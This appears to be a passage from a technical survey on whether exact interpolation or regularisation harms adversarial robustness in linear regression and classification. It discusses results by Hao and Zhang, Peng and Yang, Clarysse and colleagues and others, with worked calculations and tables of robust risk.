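These experiments show that the choice of norm matters among exact fits, but they don't compare the best exact fit with a regularised classifier that gives up the maximum margin. *Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers* (Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang, 2022) provides evidence on this comparison for test inputs without an attack. Its setting has noiseless labels, Gaussian inputs and a sparse true parameter, which should be ideal for a classifier based on the $\ell_1$ norm.

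The error of the maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier provably shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work had established this rate as an upper bound for any true parameter, so the classifier gains almost nothing from sparsity. Other classifiers constrained in the $\ell_1$ norm, including ones that maximise the average margin, reach a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ for sparse parameters. With 64 times as much data, the first rate cuts the error to a quarter and the second to an eighth.

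Regularisation helps by avoiding the overfitting that the 20 hardest examples illustrated. Some training inputs always lie near the boundary, so the true parameter's smallest margin is tiny. The paper puts this margin at order $1/\sqrt n$, but the smallest of $n$ absolute normal draws is of order $1/n$, which makes the argument stronger. For a fixed true parameter, the maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier achieves a margin of order at least $n^{-1/3}$ by overfitting the inputs near the boundary. The lower bound on the error applies to every exact fit whose $\ell_1$ margin is close to the maximum.

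Maximising the smallest margin causes the harm. Exact fitting can't be the cause, since the true parameter also fits every example and has zero robust risk. The norm affects how much harm is done, and it can matter even more when labels are noisy. Stojanovic and colleagues show that the maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier's error then falls only as $1/\sqrt{\log(d/n)}$, whereas *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (2022) proves that $\ell_p$ versions with $p$ strictly between 1 and 2 can match the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors.

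### Choosing a penalty to match the attack

A common recommendation is to penalise the weights in the norm dual to the attack's, which determines how far an attack of a given size can move the output. This is the $\ell_1$ norm for per-coordinate attacks and the Euclidean norm for Euclidean attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues reach the same recommendation in their analysis of consistent attacks. The learner cannot measure the part of the weights that a consistent attacker can exploit, but the dual norm of the whole weight vector gives an upper bound on the size of that part.

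At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the formula for the very large ridge penalty gives nonzero weights on about 900 irrelevant coordinates and a robust risk of 51%. Adding an $\ell_1$ penalty that raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 leaves about a dozen of these coordinates and lowers the robust risk to about 2%. This is a best case for sparse weights, because the true parameter has only one nonzero entry.

For less favourable cases, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives exact high-dimensional limits for classifiers trained with different penalties. The entries of the true parameter are drawn independently from a common distribution, attacks are unrestricted and the strength of each penalty is tuned. Against per-coordinate attacks, the $\ell_1$ penalty gives a lower robust error than ridge when the attack is strong and there are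 few training examples relative to the dimension, but ridge can be better otherwise. When the number of examples equals the dimension, the best penalty changes smoothly from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_1$ as the attack grows, and for some attack sizes a penalty with an exponent between 1 and 2 beats both.

As the number of examples per dimension goes to zero, the share of correct predictions that an attack can overturn vanishes only for the $\ell_1$ penalty. But any classifier's standard error also approaches 50% in this model, so the $\ell_1$ classifier does only about as well as guessing, while an attacker can make the others do worse.

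## How large the harm is and which assumptions it needs

In noiseless regression, a Euclidean attack can do only limited damage to the minimum-norm interpolator. The interpolator's orthogonal error is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is its squared length. This error is at most one quarter, so an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can move a prediction by at most $\epsilon/2$, whatever the input distribution. With isotropic inputs, the standard risk is at most 1, which keeps the robust risk below $(1+\epsilon/2)^2$, or 1.44 at $\epsilon = 0.4$. Hao and Zhang call the adversarial effect found by Donhauser and colleagues "mild", which is fair for Euclidean attacks. Their own theorem covers a case in which the adversarial risk is unbounded.

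### How fitting noise makes the risk diverge

In this theorem, the inputs have high variance in a few directions and low variance in a long tail of other directions, whose total variance is $T$. The labels contain random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the attacker may change an input by any amount up to a fixed Euclidean length. Hao and Zhang prove that if the tail is spread over many more than $n$ directions and $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $T/n$, the interpolator's standard risk goes to zero as the sample grows, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity.

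A rough calculation explains both halves of the result. The tail parts of the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, and each has squared length of about $T$. To fit an error $\xi_i$ in the label of example $i$, the interpolator can add $\xi_i/T$ times the tail part of that input to its weights, which adds $\xi_i^2/T$ to their squared length. The total over all $n$ examples is about $n\sigma^2/T$, which is the same order as the lower bound in the proof and diverges when $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $T/n$. A fresh input is almost orthogonal to the added weights, so ordinary predictions hardly change, but an attacker can change them by moving the input along the added weights. These weights are also almost orthogonal to $\theta^\star$, so a consistent attacker can exploit them too.

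In one of the paper's examples, the $i$-th variance is $i^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}$ and the noise variance is $n^{-1/4}$. The tail variance $T$ is then about $\sqrt n$. The paper's bounds imply that the standard risk falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, while the adversarial risk grows at least as fast as $n^{1/4}$.

Noise alone does not cause the divergence, which also requires a tail with many directions but little total variance. With isotropic inputs of variance 1, the total variance is $d$, which exceeds $n$, so $n\sigma^2/T$ is only about $\sigma^2/\gamma$. Fitting noise then increases the model's vulnerability by a limited amount, as in the earlier tables for $\sigma^2 = 0.2$.

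Hao and Zhang also conclude that ridge regression cannot resolve the conflict, because under further conditions no penalty makes both risks small. The theorem they base this on is weaker. It takes the ratio of the ridge model's standard risk to the interpolator's (with a factor for the length of $\theta^\star$), adds the adversarial risk divided by the squared attack size, and shows that this sum diverges for every penalty. Because the interpolator's standard risk goes to zero, the ratio can diverge even if the ridge model's standard risk also goes to zero, only more slowly.

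This happens in the same example with the penalty $\lambda = n^{-1/10}$. The sample covariance differs from the true covariance by about $n^{-1/4}$, which is much less than $\lambda$, so shrinkage adds at most about $\lambda\|\theta^\star\|_2^2$ to the standard risk. The noise adds a vanishing amount to both the risk and the length of the estimate. The standard risk goes to zero and the adversarial risk stays bounded. A penalty therefore helps far more here than in the noiseless problem, where it lowers a finite risk by a few per cent. However, the standard risk of the penalized estimator converges more slowly than that of the interpolator.

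The paper extends the divergence to very wide two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights move so little during training that the network is nearly linear in them. That result also assumes noisy labels.

### Attacks on every coordinate

The limit of $\epsilon/2$ holds for Euclidean attacks. Suppose instead that the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, and that $\theta^\star$ has a single nonzero entry. As in classification, a consistent attacker can then move the output by $\epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1$. For isotropic inputs, the orthogonal part of the interpolator points in a random direction among the irrelevant coordinates. Its entries therefore behave like normal draws with variance $q(1-q)/d$, and adding up their absolute values gives a movement of about

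$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)} .$$

At a fixed ratio $\gamma$, this grows with the square root of the dimension:

| $d$ | $n$ | Largest shift, Euclidean attack of 0.4 | Largest shift, per-coordinate attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.4 |

The correct labels have a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 1.8 is larger than most of them. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the interpolator's robust risk is 5.7, compared with 1 for predicting zero. Scaling the interpolator down makes the risk much lower, but at this attack size the best scale is zero. A rescaled interpolator does better than predicting zero only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.035.

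Much of the contrast between the two attacks comes from how their sizes are measured. Changing 2,000 coordinates by 0.1 each moves the input a Euclidean distance of 4.5, more than ten times the Euclidean budget of 0.4. The per-coordinate attack shifts the prediction about 80% as far as a Euclidean attack of length 4.5 could. If the per-coordinate budget $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, as in the classification theorem, the shift stays bounded.

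Ribeiro and Schön had found the same growth in simulations. They conjectured that projecting a unit vector onto a random $n$-dimensional subspace gives an average $\ell_1$ norm of $c\sqrt n$, with $c$ about 0.8. The formula above suggests that the constant is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798, with an extra factor of $\sqrt{1-n/d}$ when $\theta^\star$ has one nonzero entry. Adding features to a fixed number of examples therefore reduces the interpolator's Euclidean norm but not its $\ell_1$ norm, so it protects only against Euclidean attacks.

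A predictor can be vulnerable to per-coordinate attacks without fitting its training data exactly. In another example from the same paper, each of $m$ features is a faint, noisy copy of the label. The predictor that sums them with weights $1/\sqrt m$ has a standard risk of $1/m$, but its $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt m$, so its adversarial risk grows in proportion to $m$. This predictor is the best one for the known distribution, so there is no training data for it to overfit.

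The attacker in all these calculations may also be too strong. When a linear model acts directly on the inputs, the attacker can alter many more quantities than there are training examples, which *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) considers unrealistic. If a model instead computes thousands of features from a few inputs, an attacker can change only those inputs and so cannot change each feature independently. The closed form for the worst perturbation then no longer applies, which makes a precise analysis much harder.

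### A lower bound for every interpolator

So far the interpolator has been the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Jingfu Peng and Yuhong Yang prove a bound that covers every method of fitting the data exactly or nearly so. Their target is an unknown smooth function $f^\star$ on a unit cube of fixed dimension $d$, and the labels contain Gaussian errors $\xi_i$. An estimator belongs to the class $\mathcal I(\delta)$ if it comes within $\delta$ of every training label, so $\delta = 0$ means an exact fit. For attacks of size $r$ and a target of smoothness $\beta$, the worst-case adversarial risk of any such estimator is, up to constant factors, at least

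$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx .$$

The terms in $r$ and $n$ apply to every estimator, and the integral is the extra error from interpolation. Peng and Yang derive the integral using the simplest target, $f^\star = 0$. The training labels are then pure noise, so an interpolator must output approximately $\xi_i$ at the training input $X_i$. An attacker who can reach several training inputs from the test point moves to the one with the largest error.

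With noiseless labels, every $\xi_i$ is zero, and so is the integral. The theorem then gives no reason to prefer a regularised estimator, so it does not generalise the noiseless result of Donhauser and colleagues, although it covers many more estimators. The attacks also work differently. With 1,000 Gaussian examples in 8,000 dimensions, a fresh input is more than 120 units from the nearest training input, and an attack of size 0.4 cannot move it close to that training input.

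When the labels are noisy, the harm depends on how closely the estimator fits them. It is negligible if the tolerance $\delta$ exceeds a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, because hardly any label errors are that large. For an exact fit, the risk stops converging to zero once an attack typically reaches at least one training input. When the attack reaches many, the risk grows like $\log(nr^d)$, and predicting zero everywhere is then better.

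In simulations with one input between $-2$ and 2, 80 examples, noise variance 0.5 and the target $x^3-x$, Peng and Yang measured these median losses:

| Estimator | No attack | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not interpolating | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
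| Minimum-norm two-layer network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular-kernel estimator predicts almost as well as the ordinary local polynomial on unaltered inputs, but its loss under attack is five times as high. For the target $x+\cos 3x$ and attacks of size 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples raised its loss from 1.23 to 2.25 and lowered the ordinary local polynomial's from 0.19 to 0.12. Peng and Yang call this rise in loss with more data the curse of sample size.

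An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.1 in either direction can reach about 4 training inputs when there are 80 examples and about 15 when there are 300. The largest squared error among 4 normal draws with variance 0.5 averages 1.23, and among 15 it averages 2.22. This rise closely matches the increase in the experiment, so noise at the training points accounts for nearly all of the loss there.

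In another experiment, a network with three hidden layers learned to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median standard error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attacks of size 0.1 rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The error under attack was lowest at about epoch 20, slightly before the standard error reached its minimum. The increase was smaller with all seven predictors. Fuel consumption is not an exact function of weight and horsepower, so this experiment supports early stopping for noisy data but can't show what happens without noise.

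### Inputs with unequal variances

The noiseless regression theorem also assumes isotropic inputs. Donhauser and colleagues note that their formula for the robust risk extends to other covariance matrices, but the conclusion that some positive penalty always helps does not. That conclusion relies on the interpolator having the best length for standard risk, and when the inputs have unequal variances, the interpolator may already be too short.

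Consider 1,000 examples whose labels equal one strong coordinate of variance 1. Each example also has a million irrelevant coordinates of variance 0.001. These weak coordinates have a total variance of 1,000, so they give each example a direction almost unique to it, which the model can use to fit its label. The minimum-norm interpolator does half of the fitting this way, so it puts a weight of 0.5 on the strong coordinate instead of 1. Its weight vector on the weak coordinates has length 0.5. The effect on the strong coordinate is the same as that of a ridge penalty of 1, even though the penalty is only implicit.

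On fresh inputs the weak coordinates contribute almost nothing to the prediction, so the standard risk of $c$ times the interpolator is about $(1-c/2)^2$. Doubling the interpolator removes practically all of it. Doubling also doubles the component that an attacker can exploit, but at $\epsilon = 0.4$ it is still the best choice:

| Scale $c$ | Equivalent ridge penalty | Standard risk | Robust risk |
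|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 1 (interpolator) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.33 | −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 2 | close to −1 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

A negative penalty is a negative $\lambda$ in the closed form of ridge regression. In this model, it cancels part of the shrinkage caused by the weak coordinates. Slightly shortening the interpolator lowers the robust risk only if $\epsilon$ is above 1. For weaker attacks, a positive penalty makes this model worse on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

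Freeman shows that scaling up the interpolator can lower the standard risk for a broad class of covariances when $d/n$ goes to infinity, even with noisy labels. In some cases the risk falls by a fixed fraction. Scaling up generally differs from applying a negative penalty, which mainly enlarges the estimate along directions in which the training inputs vary little. The two coincide in the example only because the signal has a single direction.

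Whether a positive penalty helps depends on where the signal lies. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) finds that zero can be the best penalty for standard risk when noise is low and the high-variance directions carry sufficiently more of the signal, because a positive penalty shrinks the estimate too much along those directions. If $\theta^\star$ has no preferred direction and there is noise, the best penalty is always positive. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* finds that when the signal lies mostly along low-variance directions, a positive penalty can lower the standard risk even without noise, because the part of the signal that the model can't learn then acts much like label noise.

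Unequal variances can also make ridge regression the wrong form of shrinkage. For isotropic inputs, a tuned ridge penalty is the best way to rescale the sample directions for low standard risk. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) proves that this holds for unequal variances only if $\theta^\star$ is spread evenly, on average, over directions of high and low variance.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* cites experiments by Kobak and colleagues (2020) in which a negative penalty was best on real data. When Freeman repeated one of them, the best inflated interpolator had a slightly lower test error than the best negative penalty. On another of Kobak's datasets, a positive penalty was better and inflation did not help. These tests measured only ordinary error, so it is unknown whether inflation would also have helped against an attack.

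### Exact recovery of a sparse parameter

If $\theta^\star$ has few nonzero entries, an exact fit can have zero robust risk, but the learner has to choose the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm instead of the smallest Euclidean norm. Suppose the truth is $(1,0)$ and the only training input is $(2,1)$, so the label is 2. The exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.8, 0.4)$, while the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(1,0)$, the truth. One example isn't always enough to recover the truth this way. If the input is $(1,2)$ instead, the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(0, 0.5)$, which puts all its weight on the wrong coordinate.

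With more examples such accidents become very unlikely. Let $\theta^\star = (1,0,\dots,0)$, and let $\rho_j$ be the coefficient from regressing coordinate $j$ on the first coordinate over the training examples. Multiplying the equations for an exact fit by the first coordinate and adding them up gives

$$1 = \theta_1 + \sum_{j\ge2}\rho_j\theta_j .$$

If every $|\rho_j|$ is below 1, the right-hand side is smaller than $\|\theta\|_1$ whenever an irrelevant coordinate has any weight. Every exact fit other than $\theta^\star$ then has an $\ell_1$ norm above 1, so the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator is $\theta^\star$. With 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, the largest $|\rho_j|$ is typically about 0.12, so the condition holds. For a parameter with $s$ nonzero entries, classical compressed sensing theory says that recovery requires roughly $2s\ln(d/s)$ Gaussian examples, which is about 130 for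 10 nonzero entries among 8,000.

In the same setting, the minimum-norm interpolator recovers only an eighth of the squared length of $\theta^\star$. Which interpolator the learner chooses can therefore matter far more than whether it interpolates or regularises. But the learner has to know that $\theta^\star$ is sparse. There is always a minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator with at most $n$ nonzero entries, and it cannot represent a parameter that uses all 8,000 coordinates.

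Adversarial training can find the sparse solution. The threshold theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues holds for attacks in any norm, and against weak per-coordinate attacks, adversarial training gives the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator. If $\theta^\star$ has one nonzero entry, shortening it by a small fraction raises the average residual by about 0.80 times that fraction and reduces how far an attack can move the prediction by $\epsilon$ times that fraction. Shortening therefore lowers the adversarial loss only if $\epsilon$ is above 0.80. Moving weight to the irrelevant coordinates does not lower the loss either, because their correlations with the label are too small. So training against attacks of size 0.1 recovers $\theta^\star$ exactly, even though the attacks can change the relevant coordinate. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* also reports sparse solutions in experiments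 with per-coordinate attacks.

Exact recovery relies on noiseless numerical labels. The maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier, which learns only from signs, does not achieve it.

### Attacks along the signal

Consistent perturbations exploit only the weights a model should not have. Many real disturbances weaken the evidence for the correct answer without changing that answer. For example, a sticker may cover part of a road sign, or poor light may darken a bird in a photograph. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) study such attacks on a linear classifier with noiseless labels and find that adversarial training can increase robust error, which it is supposed to reduce.

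In this model, the first coordinate is $a$ for one class and $-a$ for the other, and the remaining coordinates are independent Gaussian noise, here with variance 1. The attacker changes only the first coordinate, by less than $a$, so its sign still gives the correct class. Because there are more noise coordinates than examples, a classifier can separate the training data using those coordinates alone, with a margin $m$ of roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$.

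Training against attacks of size $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ has the same effect as moving every example closer to the true boundary, which makes the first coordinate less useful for raising the margin. For a classifier of length 1 with weight $w$ on that coordinate, the smallest margin is at most

$$w\,(a-\epsilon_{\text{train}}) + \sqrt{1-w^2}\;m .$$

This is largest when the weight on the first coordinate and the length of the remaining weights are in the ratio $(a-\epsilon_{\text{train}})/m$. The robust error on test inputs attacked with size $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is then

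$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(a-\epsilon_{\text{train}})(a-\epsilon_{\text{test}})}{m}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. It rises with $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ for every size of the test attack, including zero.

For 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions with $a = 6$, the margin $m$ is about 4.4. Under test attacks of size 4.5, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2%, while adversarial training against the same attacks gives about 30%. The attack affects the adversarially trained classifier less, but this classifier uses the true coordinate so little that it makes many more mistakes.

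Both classifiers fit all their training examples, so exact fitting does not explain the difference between 2% and 30%. Ridge regularisation would not help much, because with so few examples, maximising the average margin gives nearly the same direction as maximising the minimum margin. The benefit of regularisation in the earlier classification experiments therefore depends on the attack's direction as well as its norm.

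Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to attacks with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, because the best such attack concentrates on the first coordinate. They conjecture that the robust maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifier would suffer in the same way, even though it should be well suited to a sparse ground truth.

The effect also occurs in image classifiers with few training examples. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against black masks of 2 by 2 pixels gave a higher robust error than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds, the attacks changed the lighting of the images. With 20 training images, stronger adversarial training made the networks slightly less sensitive to lighting but raised their standard error by much more, so the robust error increased. With enough training images, adversarial training reduced the robust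 error on both datasets.
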